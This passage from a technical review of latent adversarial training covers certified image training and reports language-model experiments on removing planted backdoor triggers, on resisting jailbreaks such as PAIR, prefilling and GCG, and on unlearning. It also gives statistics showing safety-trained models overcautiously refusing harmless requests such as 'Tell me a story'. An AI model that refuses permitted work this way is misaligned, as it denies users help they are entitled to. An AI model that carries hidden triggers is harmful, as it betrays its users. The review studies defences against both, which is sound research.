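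IBP training computes its loss from the lowest value in the interval for *m*. With the usual loss for two classes, ln(1 + *e*⁻ᵐ), this gives 0.74. The loss is 0.55 on the original image and 0.64 on the worst permitted one, so the last 0.10 comes from a state that no permitted image can produce. Training could remove the negative margins by raising the constant from 2.1 to 2.3, but this would also push every other image toward the same class, including images that belong to the other class.

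The excess compounds in larger networks. *Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) found that most layers of weights multiply the width of the box by 10 to 100. IBP training keeps the boxes small partly by leaving more hidden units inactive. On CIFAR-10 images, 26% of the units were active in a network trained with IBP, compared with 36.5% in one trained against ordinary pixel attacks.

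### Charging for less of the box

A box that contains every reachable state satisfies the coverage premise of the relaxation argument, but penalizing failures throughout the box lowers accuracy. Two methods made this drop smaller by penalizing failures in only part of the box.

COLT, which Balunović and Vechev introduced in 2020, resembles LAT more closely. It uses a relaxation tighter than a box to enclose the activations that permitted images can produce at a hidden layer. An adversary then looks for points inside this region that make the later layers fail, and training corrects the network at those points. Both methods penalize failures at hidden states that may match no input, but COLT's region, unlike a LAT ball, provably contains every state that a permitted image can produce.

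SABR, the method of Müller and colleagues, runs an ordinary attack to find a bad image, then passes a small box around that image through the network instead of the full box. In the two-pixel example, (1.0, 0.9) is one of the worst permitted images. A box one-fifth the original size, moved to fit inside the permitted range, is centered at (0.98, 0.9). IBP then gives a lowest margin of 0.06, which is closer to the true value of 0.1 than the −0.1 it gave for the full box.

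Müller and colleagues compared these results on CIFAR-10, taking the figures for other methods from earlier papers. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unchanged images. Certified accuracy is the percentage of test images on which a verifier proves that the network stays correct for every permitted change.

| Method | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
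| IBP | 66.84 | 52.85 | 48.94 | 34.97 |
| COLT | 78.4 | 60.5 | 51.7 | 27.5 |
| SABR | 79.24 | 62.84 | 52.38 | 35.13 |

With changes of up to 2/255 per pixel, SABR's clean accuracy was 12 points higher than IBP's and its certified accuracy was 10 points higher, so much of the clean accuracy lost with IBP had brought no provable protection. At 8/255, COLT kept more clean accuracy than IBP but certified fewer images, and SABR's advantage was small. On MNIST, a much easier set of handwritten digits, all these methods kept clean accuracy above 97%, so the loss of clean accuracy also depends on how hard the task is.

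The directions of the weight updates support the same conclusion. Müller and colleagues used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are unrelated, to compare the update that would lower each robust loss with the update that would lower the ordinary loss. The similarity was 0.56 for IBP and 0.81 for SABR, so penalizing the whole box, as IBP does, pulled the network further away from its ordinary task.

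SABR's small box leaves out most of the permitted images, so a low training loss doesn't prove that the network classifies all of them correctly. A slower and far more precise verifier has to prove that after training. As Müller and colleagues shrank the box, clean accuracy kept rising, while certified accuracy rose at first and then fell once the training became too weak.

COLT's adversary has a different limitation. *Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness*, a 2020 paper on a related method, reports that strong adversarial points are easy to find when the hidden region is loose, and that they lie far from the region's boundary. Correcting the network at such points does not necessarily tighten the region. This fits Jermyn's view that an adversary that always succeeds has too much freedom.

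### Tighter regions sometimes trained worse networks

If impossible states were the whole problem, a region that excludes more of them should always give a better network. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, tested five relaxations, using each for both training and certification. They scored tightness by how many images each relaxation could certify on one ordinary network over a range of perturbation sizes, with a higher score for a tighter relaxation. Certified accuracy after training was:

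| Relaxation | Tightness score | MNIST, changes up to 0.3 | CIFAR-10, changes up to 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8 | 29.0 |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7 | 20.0 |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4 | 24.3 |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8 | 22.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2 | out of memory |

The loosest relaxation won on both datasets. Across all their tests, none of the tighter ones beat it consistently.

The cause must lie in the training process, because Jovanović and colleagues prove that the best solution under a strictly tighter relaxation is never worse, since the tighter relaxation certifies every network that the looser one does. But gradient descent may not find that solution, and they identify two likely obstacles.

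Some relaxations have bounds that jump as the weights change. CROWN switches between two formulas for a hidden unit's lower bound, depending on which gives the tighter fit. In a small example with one adjustable weight, its bound on the output drops from 1 to 0 as the weight crosses zero, and the gradient doesn't reflect the drop. Other bounds are continuous but depend on the weights in a very complicated way. IBP's output bounds are piecewise linear in the first layer's weights, while DeepZ's are ratios of polynomials, and each layer can multiply their degree by three times the layer's width. Such functions have many poor solutions where gradient descent can get stuck.

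Looser relaxations still do harm when nothing else improves. When Jovanović and colleagues progressively widened the IBP intervals on MNIST, certified accuracy fell from 85.4% to 13.4%. COLT, which uses the DeepZ relaxation, beat IBP at 2/255, perhaps because it trains on points inside the region and not directly on the region's bound. For LAT, this means a realism constraint can remove impossible states and still produce a worse model if it makes the loss harder to minimize.

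### Certified training in 2025 and 2026

Progress since then has been slower than the published comparisons suggested. *CTBENCH* (2024) retrained the main methods with equal care and found that much of the newer methods' advantage disappeared. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, compared whole tradeoff curves. For each method, they searched for the settings at which neither clean nor certified accuracy can improve without lowering the other. Recent gains shrank again, especially for large perturbations.

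No method was best everywhere. SABR generally did better where clean accuracy was high, while MTL-IBP did better on certified accuracy. MTL-IBP combines the IBP loss with the loss on an ordinary adversarial image:

$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{IBP}}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$$

Raising α puts more weight on the worst point of the box, whether or not that point is reachable. Kaulen and colleagues report that IBP-based methods still perform best among those that train on relaxations, but that their networks are generally still far less accurate on clean images than conventionally trained ones.

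Some of this loss comes from the relaxation, not from robustness itself. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (February 2026) identifies a different family, Lipschitz-based methods, as the clear leader on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. These methods limit how much a network's output can change when its input changes. SortNet, an early example, beat SABR on both clean accuracy (54.84%) and certified accuracy (40.39%) in the comparison by Müller and colleagues.

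The networks are still small. In June 2026, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* tested its method on a seven-layer network using MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet.

### From pixels to tokens

These results probably overstate how much a safety penalty has to hurt a language model's performance. An image classifier must name the correct class at every point of the region, so it faces a full-loss penalty, while a failure-only penalty requires much less. Comparing whole tradeoff curves is still directly applicable to language models, because two LAT runs with different perturbation sizes may only be different points on the same curve.

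The guarantee does not carry over to hidden triggers, because COLT and IBP derive their regions in the hidden layers from a specification of the input, such as a change of at most 2/255 per pixel. The developer has no such specification for a trigger without knowing its wording, length or place in the prompt. A box around the embeddings of all 32,000 tokens, at every position, would cover any trigger that fits in the prompt, but nearly all of its volume would correspond to no token, and every later layer could add more impossible states. LAT's small ball avoids that excess but isn't proven to cover the trigger.

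Training on an incomplete region was also acceptable for SABR because a verifier checked the finished network. Kaulen and colleagues note that hard verification problems often still can't be solved, even for image classifiers. A developer who has run LAT on a language model with billions of parameters has no comparable way to check the model against every prompt.

On-manifold training left the photo classifier with 0.25% accuracy under pixel attack. Similarly, an adversary confined to a manifold estimated from ordinary prompts could miss a hidden trigger in a language model. The comparison is imperfect, because somebody could send the classifier any of the attacked images, but no prompt would produce most perturbed activations.

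## What latent training has cost language models, and which planted triggers it removed

Language models have no certificates like those for small image classifiers, so the evidence for LAT comes from experiments. In the most direct experiments, researchers plant a trigger in a model, run LAT without the trigger, and check whether the trigger still works. LAT usually weakened planted triggers, but some runs strengthened them. The loss of capability ranged from a drop of less than one point on a knowledge test to refusal of most harmless requests. It is still unclear how much of that loss comes from penalizing states that no prompt produces.

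### Removing trojans without knowing what they do

Casper and colleagues ran the broadest test, on one image model and two language models. They first fine-tuned each model on data that planted eight trojans, then fine-tuned it again on clean data without triggers. During the second fine-tuning, they perturbed the model with LAT, with adversarial changes to the input (the embeddings, for text), or with random changes to the activations that had the same norm as LAT's. The adversarial attacks were untargeted, so the training used no information about what the trojans did.

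The group ran each method several times with different perturbation sizes and tested each run at several points. The many resulting models balanced clean performance and robustness differently. The group compared the methods by their Pareto frontiers, tradeoff curves like those Kaulen and colleagues drew for image classifiers.

The image model was a classifier trained on ImageNet. Four of its trojans responded to a patch pasted onto the image, and four to a feature that some ordinary photos already contain. LAT produced every model on the frontiers. It improved the area under the frontier by 68% more than training on perturbed pixels did, both for patch trojans and for 18 kinds of attack that the training had not used. Its advantage was only 1.5% for natural features, which matter most here because a trigger such as today's date is also an ordinary feature of the input.

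The second model classified passages by whether they described someone being injured. Its trojans were eight mislabeled sentences, each repeated 250 times in the training data. One described a robot doctor healing a patient but was labeled as an injury. LAT beat embedding perturbations by about 1%, both at removing trojans and at resisting misleading passages written by people. It was ahead mainly among models that balanced the two measures. Elsewhere on the frontier, embedding perturbations or random noise sometimes did better.

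The third was Llama-2-7B-chat. Each trojan paired a keyword, such as "echo", with a nonsense sentence, and appeared in 25 training examples. The group planted the same eight trojans in two experiments, one using conversations from Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless data and the other using BeaverTails. A high loss on the nonsense sentences after retraining meant that the model had forgotten them. On the Anthropic data, LAT gave better tradeoffs than embedding perturbations. On BeaverTails, embedding perturbations were better at removing trojans, although LAT was better at making the model forget harmful text. Since the model and the trojans were the same, the choice of conversations must have reversed the result, and a developer facing an unknown trigger could not tell which case applied.

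### Training that strengthened the trojan

Some runs on Llama-2 strengthened a trojan: the loss on its nonsense sentence fell, although the training data never contained the keyword. This happened with LAT, embedding perturbations and random noise, depending on the settings and on when training stopped. Random noise involves no search for failures, so the search is not the only cause. Continued training on clean conversations may be enough to cause it, though Casper and colleagues did not report a run without perturbations.

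A developer would have trouble noticing this, because the model's performance on clean conversations can improve while the trojan gets stronger, and measuring the trojan requires the trigger. The researchers could draw their frontiers because they had planted the trojans themselves. They also chose LAT's layer by its results, so the frontiers show what a well-chosen LAT run can do. A developer can't expect as much from a single run chosen without the trigger. Casper and colleagues also say that LAT was less predictable than adversarial training and took more effort to configure.

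Their measure of clean performance was also narrow, covering only accuracy or loss on held-out examples of the same kind as the training data. A chat model could keep a low loss on such examples and still refuse many harmless requests.

### Removing backdoors when the bad behavior is known

Sheshadri and colleagues tested targeted LAT on five language models from a public competition on finding backdoors. The organizers had trained each model to answer harmful requests whenever a secret keyword appeared.

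Sheshadri and colleagues retrained the models without the keywords, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. In the LAT version, an adversary at layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 pushed the model toward the harmful answer during this training. A separate reward model, trained to tell safe answers from unsafe ones, scored the results. Higher scores are safer. The table shows four of the five models:

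| Keyword | Before, with keyword | DPO, with keyword | DPO and LAT, with keyword | DPO and LAT, no keyword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 4.33 |
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

DPO alone did little in most cases, and in the fifth model it strengthened the backdoor. Without the keyword, the models were already more likely to give harmless answers, so DPO had little to correct. The latent adversary brought out the harmful behavior without the keyword, so DPO could train against it.

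The backdoors partly remained in all four models, where the keyword still lowered the score, by almost four points for ILoveAppleJuice. Adding a red team's guesses at the keywords to the training prompts raised that model's score on prompts with the keyword to only 0.69. On prompts without the keyword, LAT lowered scores little compared with DPO alone. When the training prompts did not include the guesses, the largest drop was about half a point, in the fifth model.

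These results are stronger than those on Llama-2's nonsense sentences, but the task was also easier. The backdoors all led to the same broad behavior, answering harmful requests, and the adversary was optimized to elicit that behavior. The results therefore support using LAT against a hidden trigger for a known kind of harm, but they provide little evidence about triggers for behavior that the developer has not imagined.

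### Jailbreaks and unlearning

In their jailbreak experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues started from refusal training, which raises the probability of refusals and lowers that of harmful answers on a set of harmful requests. They then added perturbations to the embeddings and to four hidden layers, and ran each version with three random seeds. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the averages in percent were:

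| Measure | Original | Refusal training | With perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 63.8 | 63.9 | 61.3 |
| MT-Bench | 83.9 | 83.6 | 82.9 |
| Harmless requests answered | 100 | 100 | 99.8 |
| Success of PAIR attack | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Success of prefilling attack | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| Success of GCG attack | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |

MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and MT-Bench grades open-ended answers. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite a harmful request until the target model complies. Prefilling supplies the start of a compliant answer, and GCG appends to the request a string of tokens found by a gradient-guided search.

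The perturbations made the model harder to attack in all three ways but lowered its MMLU score by 2.6 points. A stricter automatic grader counted many more attacks as successful, including 54% of PAIR attacks on the original model, but ranked the methods similarly.

On Llama-2-7B-chat, adding latent perturbations to training that already used embedding perturbations lowered the MT-Bench score from 62.2 to 58.6. The share of harmless requests answered went from 94.4% to 96.2%, a change within sampling error, so by this measure the latent perturbations did not make the model refuse more.

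An untargeted version on Llama-3, whose adversary was optimized only to prevent refusals, did less damage to general performance than the targeted one, but it also protected much less against prefilling and GCG. Both versions trained the model to give the same refusals to the same harmful requests and differed only in the adversary's goal. The comparison therefore doesn't test whether untargeted training does more damage when it penalizes every wrong answer.

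LAT also improved unlearning, the removal of specific knowledge from a model. When the group tried to remove dangerous biology and computer-security knowledge from Zephyr-7B, adding LAT to the unlearning method RMU lowered MMLU by 1.2 points. Adding LAT to another method, gradient ascent, slightly raised scores on a set of exam questions. The removed knowledge remained easy to recover. With LAT, retraining on two relevant examples closed 60% of the gap to the original model, compared with 75% without LAT.

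### How often the trained models refuse harmless requests

How often a model refuses harmless requests after latent training depends on which requests researchers test. Sheshadri and colleagues had GPT-4 write harmless requests in the style of their harmful ones, and their Llama-3 model answered nearly all of them. Other groups used requests that sound more dangerous than they are and got very different results.

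*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) introduced CAT, which trains a model to refuse harmful requests while an adversary perturbs the embeddings. The researchers wrote 40 harmless requests with the same grammar as the harmful training examples, such as "Tell me how to kill a linux process". After CAT, Phi-3-mini answered 65% of them, down from 97.5%. Gemma-2B and Mistral-7B still answered all of them.

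Standard benchmarks can miss such refusals because researchers usually give a model MMLU questions without the chat template, the markers that tell it that it is in a conversation. Xhonneux and colleagues gave their models 5,700 MMLU questions with the template. The original models refused none, but Zephyr-7B refused 217 after CAT, and another Zephyr-style model, trained with R2D2, refused 308. A lower refusal count without the template is therefore no evidence that a model is still willing to help.

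R2D2 trains against token strings found by GCG, all of which a user could type. The resulting model answered only 42.5% of the 40 harmless requests. It refused "Tell me a story" but agreed to "Could you please tell me a story?" The same change of wording got it to explain how to build a bomb. It had apparently learned to refuse blunt commands, a style common to the harmful training examples. So training only on prompts a user could type can still make a model badly over-cautious.

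*MixAT* (2025) covers more models and a larger test, XSTest, which contains 250 harmless requests designed to provoke unnecessary refusals. The MixAT method perturbs the embeddings of harmful requests, by default half in their plain form and half rewritten as persuasive text. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of XSTest requests that the model answered, followed by the percentage of 40 harmful requests for which at least one of several attacks worked.

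| Training | Zephyr-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8 / 100 | 98.0 / 90.0 | 99.2 / 100 |
| CAT | 50.0 / 67.5 | 48.4 / 82.5 | 52.4 / 92.5 |
| Targeted LAT | 93.2 / 97.5 | 84.4 / 67.5 | 78.8 / 75.0 |
| Rewritten requests, no perturbation | 94.0 / 77.5 | 84.4 / 70.0 | 71.6 / 85.0 |
| MixAT | 74.0 / 15.0 | 40.0 / 25.0 | 40.4 / 15.0 |

The LAT models in this table, which the researchers trained themselves, answered more harmless requests than the CAT models did, but on Zephyr at least one attack still worked for almost every harmful request. The Llama-3 model released by Sheshadri and colleagues was more robust, with a second number of 40.0, but answered only 63.6% of XSTest. It did answer all 40 harmless requests from Xhonneux and colleagues, so a small or easy test would not have revealed the problem.

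### Reducing refusals after training

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, compared several defenses on 130 prompts from OR-Bench, another collection of harmless requests that sound harmful. Llama-3-8B originally refused 10.0% of them, but it refused 18.6% after refusal training, 37.2% after untargeted LAT and 44.6% after targeted LAT.

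The group also found that in the original model's deeper layers, the activations of harmless prompts that merely sound harmful were close to those of other harmless prompts. After adversarial training, they lay between the activations of harmless and harmful prompts. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, likewise found that LAT changed how Llama-2 represents refusal, concentrating it in fewer directions.

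Yi and colleagues use this geometry to undo some of the refusals while the model runs. At each chosen layer, a linear classifier with weights *w* and offset *b* estimates the probability that an activation *h* belongs to a harmless prompt that sounds harmful. If the estimate exceeds a small threshold *P*₀, the method makes the shortest shift that brings it down to *P*₀:

$$h' = h+\frac{\log\frac{P_0}{1-P_0}-(w\cdot h+b)}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

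The shift moves the activation toward those of clearly harmless prompts. It lowered the refusal rate of models that the group had trained to withstand the removal of refusal signals, from 83.1% to 45.0% on Mistral-7B and from 48.5% to 33.1% on Gemma-7B. Both rates are still well above the original models' 22.5% and 13.1%. For Llama-3, the rate was 52.3% without the shift, and the paper gives the rate with it as 26.2% in one place and 36.2% in another.

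The shift can weaken the defense. On Mistral-7B, the shift raised the strongest attack's success rate from 10.7% to 26.4%, though on Llama-3 the rate fell sharply. Yi and colleagues also trained their classifiers on OR-Bench prompts, so the benefit may be smaller for harmless requests of a different kind.

### The same method, with very different results

Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Personality Alignment*, measured much larger losses from targeted LAT than Sheshadri and colleagues had. Their scores in percent were:

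| Model and training | Harmless requests answered | GSM8K | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, original | 99 | 75.4 | 63.0 | 79.4 |
| Llama-3, LAT | 92 | 45.8 | 61.3 | 76.3 |
| Llama-3, CAT | 92 | 67.7 | 60.5 | 68.6 |
| Llama-2, original | 78 | 24.4 | 46.4 | 63.2 |
| Llama-2, LAT | 13 | 7.7 | 43.8 | 18.9 |
| Llama-2, CAT | 67 | 22.4 | 45.4 | 55.5 |

LAT lowered Llama-3's MMLU score by less than two points, but its score on GSM8K, a grade-school math test, fell by almost 30. Testing only on MMLU would have missed most of this loss. Solving a math problem takes a chain of steps that a small disturbance can break, whereas an MMLU answer is a single letter.

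The Llama-2 model in the later study was practically useless. Sheshadri and colleagues had applied the same method to the same original model and reported that it answered 96.2% of harmless requests and scored 58.6 on MT-Bench. They used only one of MT-Bench's two rounds of questions, but the later study's model scored 23.8 even in the first round alone. Differences in the training runs or the test setup must explain most of the gap.

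*MixAT* had similar trouble and could not reproduce the robustness of the released Llama-3 model using the public code. One of its LAT runs on Zephyr-7B reduced MMLU from 56.2% to 22.9%, about what random guessing gives with four choices. A badly tuned run can harm performance far more than LAT requires, so a single figure for the harm would mean little.

Le and colleagues proposed a milder variant of LAT that perturbs latent activations while the model agrees or disagrees with 66 statements about personality, such as "I choose words with care". The training data contain no harmful requests. On Llama-3, the variant reduced the success rate of GCG attacks from 27% to 0% and of PAIR attacks from 25% to 3%, close to the results of ordinary LAT, while the GSM8K score fell only from 75.4% to 73.7%. The paper reports a worst capability loss of 0.9%, but its results show MT-Bench falling from 79.4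 to 73.4. On Llama-2, the variant barely reduced capability but provided very little protection.

On a harder part of OR-Bench, the LAT model refused 99.6% of harmless prompts and the personality-trained model refused 97.3%. Le and colleagues present the difference as an improvement. Without the original model's refusal rate, though, these figures don't show how much either method increased refusals.

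### Separating the possible causes

Some of the capability lost after LAT may come from the many refusals in the training data, or from the disturbance that any further fine-tuning can cause to what a model has learned, rather than from unreachable states.

The simplest control for both is to repeat the training on the same data without perturbations. A fuller comparison also includes training with random perturbations of equal norm and training with an equally strong adversary confined to realistic states.

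Let *U*₀ be the original model's capability. Let *U*<sub>D</sub> be its capability after training on the same data without perturbation, *U*<sub>R</sub> after training with realistic perturbations, and *U*<sub>A</sub> after training with unrestricted ones. The total loss is then

$$U_0-U_A=\underbrace{(U_0-U_D)}_{\text{data and fine-tuning}}+\underbrace{(U_D-U_R)}_{\text{realistic perturbations}}+\underbrace{(U_R-U_A)}_{\text{lifting the restriction}}$$

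The last term estimates over-conservatism if the two models it compares are equally safe on real prompts. A researcher could split the first term by training on the same number of ordinary conversations that contain no refusals.

No study ran all of these controls:

| Study | Same data, no perturbation | Random, equal norm | Realistic, equal norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
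| Sheshadri and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Xhonneux and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| *MixAT* | Yes, on Zephyr-7B | No | No |
| Yi and colleagues | Refusal training, data possibly different | No | Similar method, norm not matched |
| Le and colleagues | No | No | No |

The "similar method" is ReFAT, from *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024). ReFAT perturbs activations along the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts. Real jailbreaks shift activations in much the same direction, so these perturbations are more realistic than an unrestricted adversary's. When the researchers instead set the activations' component along this direction to zero, performance dropped noticeably in small early experiments. They suspected that the resulting activations were too unlike normal ones.

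In the comparison by Yi and colleagues, the ReFAT model refused 29.2% of the harmless prompts, against 37.2% for untargeted LAT and 44.6% for targeted LAT. This is the order one would expect if unrealistic states add to over-refusal, but with 130 prompts, the gap between ReFAT and untargeted LAT could be chance. The strongest type of attack succeeded 12.9% of the time against targeted LAT and 88.1% of the time against ReFAT, so these two models were not equally safe.

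### What the same-data controls found

Several studies allow a comparison of MMLU scores with and without perturbation. Some of these perturbations were in the embeddings, which most often match no token either:

| Training and model | Original | Same data, no perturbation | With perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training, Llama-3-8B (Sheshadri and colleagues) | 63.8 | 63.9 | 61.3 |
| Backdoor removal, typical result (Sheshadri and colleagues) | 46.4 | 46.5 | 45.8 |
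| Unlearning Harry Potter, Llama-2-7B (Sheshadri and colleagues) | 46.7 | 45.6 | 43.9 |
| Preference training, Gemma-2B (Xhonneux and colleagues) | 38.9 | 38.8 | 37.5 |
| Preference training, Phi-3-mini (Xhonneux and colleagues) | 69.4 | 65.3 | 67.2 |
| Rewritten harmful requests, Zephyr-7B (*MixAT*) | 56.2 | 56.0 | 56.3 |

Perturbation lowered the score by 0.7 to 2.6 points in four cases and raised it in two. On Phi-3-mini, fine-tuning lowered the score more without perturbation than with it. Someone who compared the perturbed Phi-3-mini only with the original model would wrongly blame the perturbations for the loss, which they had if anything reduced.

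For Gemma-2B, by contrast, comparison with the original model understates how much the attacks reduced performance. Preference training without attacks raised its score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, by 9.4 points, while training with attacks lowered it by 2.6. The attacks therefore reduced the score by 12 points relative to the control trained on the same data. Training without attacks left GCG about as successful as before on both models, so the protection came from the attacks.

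The evidence on over-refusal is mixed. Yi and colleagues found that Llama-3's refusals rose 8.6 points after refusal training and a further 18.6 points after untargeted LAT. If the data were comparable, perturbation caused most of the increase.

*MixAT* makes a cleaner comparison and reports a different result. Training Zephyr-7B on rewritten harmful requests alone lowered the share of XSTest requests it answered from 98.8% to 94.0%. Perturbing the embeddings of those same requests lowered it only slightly more, to 93.6%, and cut the share of harmful requests for which at least one attack succeeded from 77.5% to 12.5%. A model trained with perturbations of only plain harmful requests answered just 45.6% of XSTest requests. Both perturbed models were trained on embeddings that match no text, but only the one trained on plain requests became much more cautious, so the choice of requests to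 perturb seems to have mattered more than the perturbation itself.

The region around a plain harmful request may include states that harmless prompts produce, as in the example of killing a Python process. The resulting loss comes from choosing the wrong desired output for reachable states, so it isn't over-conservatism in the strict sense. Yi and colleagues' finding that harmless prompts drift toward harmful ones fits this explanation. Restricting the adversary to realistic states would not prevent the problem.

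Chance variation between runs is another obstacle. In *MixAT*, three runs of the default method, differing only in random seed, answered 88.4%, 74.0% and 62.8% of XSTest, though their scores on multiple-choice tests differed by less than a point. The standard deviation on XSTest was about 13 points, so each method would need roughly 13 runs for a 10-point difference between two methods to equal two standard errors. Most of the refusal rates in this literature come from one run of each method, on open models of at most 32 billion parameters.

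## How perturbation size and layer decide which triggers are covered

Whether LAT's adversary can reach the state that a hidden trigger would produce depends on how far it may move an activation and on the layer where it acts. If the limit on distance is too small for the adversary to reach that state, raising the limit does not always help, and a model with only two coordinates shows why.

### A round region that cannot do both jobs

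Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, *x* and *z*. Ordinary prompts produce one of two states, (−4, 0) or (4, 0), and the two need different answers. The trigger raises *z* and leaves *x* alone, and the model fails whenever *z* is 6 or more. LAT draws a round region of radius *r* around each ordinary state:

$$(x\mp 4)^2+z^2\le r^2$$

No radius *r* both covers the trigger and keeps the task intact. The region reaches the failure only when *r* is at least 6, but the two regions touch at (0, 0) when *r* is 4 and overlap beyond that. Where they overlap, a full-loss penalty requires two different answers at the same state, which no model can give. When *r* is 5, training already damages the task and still misses the trigger. By *r* = 6, 22% of each region lies inside the other.

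An ellipse does both. Let each region extend 3 units in *x* and 6 units in *z*:

$$\frac{(x\mp 4)^2}{9}+\frac{z^2}{36}\le 1$$

The regions now reach *z* = 6 and leave a gap between *x* = −1 and *x* = 1. Each has half the area of a circle of radius 6, so the penalty also applies to fewer states. However, this requires knowing to extend the regions along *z*, which is 0 on every ordinary prompt.

Scaling the activations does not help, because coverage depends on the ratio between the distance to the trigger and the distance to a prompt that needs a different answer. If the earlier layers move the ordinary states to −7 and 7, regions of radius 6 no longer touch. But if *z* stretches in the same proportion, the trigger moves to *z* = 10.5 and lies outside them.

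The collision also depends on the loss. An untargeted adversary with a radius of 6 can cause a wrong answer either by crossing *x* = 0 or by reaching the trigger. Crossing takes only 4 units, so it may never reach the trigger. A targeted adversary gains nothing by crossing, because the other ordinary state isn't harmful. It would move straight up to (4, 6), where the right answer is still clear. A failure-only penalty again avoids the conflict, whatever the radius. The two-coordinate model is therefore an argument against combining large round regions with a full-loss penalty, but a much weaker argument against large regions as such.

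### The same trigger at different distances

The distance to a trigger also depends on how the developer measures it. LAT usually uses the L2 norm, which is ordinary Euclidean length. The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all the numbers in the activation, and the L∞ norm takes the largest of these changes.

Suppose later layers compute the trigger coordinate as a weighted sum of neurons, *z* = *w* · *h*, where *w* has Euclidean length 1. In one model, a single neuron carries the trigger with a weight of 1. In another, 100 neurons share it with a weight of 0.1 each. Raising *z* to 6 takes a change of 6 in the single neuron, or a change of 0.6 in each of the 100, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 6. The smallest perturbation that works has this size:

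| Norm | Trigger in one neuron | Trigger spread over 100 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 6 | 60 |
| L2 | 6 | 6 |
| L∞ | 6 | 0.6 |

In general, the smallest size under the L*p* norm is 6/‖*w*‖<sub>q</sub>, where 1/*p* + 1/*q* = 1.

An L∞ limit of 1 covers the spread-out trigger but misses the one stored in a single neuron, while an L1 limit of 10 does the reverse. A developer who doesn't know how a trigger is stored could raise either limit until it covers both, but the region would then include many more perturbations. With an L∞ limit of 6, the adversary may change all 4,096 neurons of a Llama-2-7B activation by 6 each, which gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 384. With an L1 limit of 60, it may change one neuron by 60. The L2 norm treats the two triggers alike, which is a good reason to prefer it when the developer knows nothing about the trigger.

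A change of 6 counts the same in the L2 norm whether the neuron normally varies by 0.1 or by 50. Casper and colleagues tried scaling the change allowed in each neuron to that neuron's spread within the batch, but this made no clear difference to their results.

Researchers also have to specify whether the limit applies at each token position or to the whole prompt. A limit of 6 at each of 100 positions allows a total Euclidean length of 60. If a limit of 6 applies to the whole prompt instead, the adversary can still flip a switch that needs 6 units at one position, but not one that needs 6 units at each of several positions.

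### Jermyn's limits on the adversary

Jermyn's *Latent Adversarial Training* suggests limiting the size of each change the adversary makes, limiting how many activations it may change (perhaps to 10% of a layer), and barring it from changing the last few layers.

The ban is the easiest to justify. Take Jermyn's example of a model that must never output the word "kill". After the last layer, the model scores each word by multiplying the activation *h* by a vector *u* for that word (leaving out a final normalization). To lift "kill" above the current top word, the adversary can shift *h* along the difference between the two words' vectors, and the shift needs a length of

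$$\frac{(u_{\text{top}}-u_{\text{kill}})\cdot h}{\|u_{\text{top}}-u_{\text{kill}}\|}$$

If "kill" scores 20 points lower than another word and the difference between their vectors has length 4, a shift of 5 along that difference is enough to close the gap. Earlier computation can't prevent this, because only the word vectors are applied after the shift. Training could change those vectors to make "kill" hard to produce, but that would make it hard to produce in every context, including advice on how to kill weeds.

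Jermyn expects the banned part to stay at a few layers as models grow, so that researchers could inspect it with interpretability tools instead.

Sparsity prevents an adversary from replacing the model's whole state, but it can also prevent the adversary from reaching a trigger. If a trigger is spread evenly over all 4,096 neurons and the adversary may change only a tenth of them, the required L2 length grows by a factor of the square root of 10, from 6 to about 19. Yi and colleagues varied the share of dimensions that their training perturbed, starting with those in which harmful and harmless prompts differ most consistently. Protection against jailbreaks improved as the share grew to 80% and got worse after that. Overly strong perturbations also made the model's text less fluent. The best share for jailbreaks was far above Jermyn's 10%, though a trigger might behave differently.

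The commenter who objected that a small cap would miss a very large RSA-2048 signal proposed a budget instead. The adversary could use it for a large change to a few activations or small changes to many. The budget could be an L1 or L2 norm, and changes in later layers could use up more of it. By the arithmetic in the table, an L1 budget favors triggers stored in a few neurons, which is the case the commenter had in mind.

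Jermyn agreed and proposed the cap of roughly *N*ᵈ described earlier. The tighter version multiplies the largest eigenvalues of each layer's weights, although for a general matrix the correct quantity is the largest singular value, which is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. If each of 32 layers can stretch a vector by a factor of 1.2, the cap is about 340 times the size of the input. At a factor of 2, it is over 4 billion times. Either cap would probably let the adversary reach the switch, along with vast numbers of states that no prompt produces.

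The reply also suggests dropping the hard limit and charging the adversary for the size of its edits. In the notation used so far, that amounts to

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x)+\delta),y\big)-\lambda\|\delta\|$$

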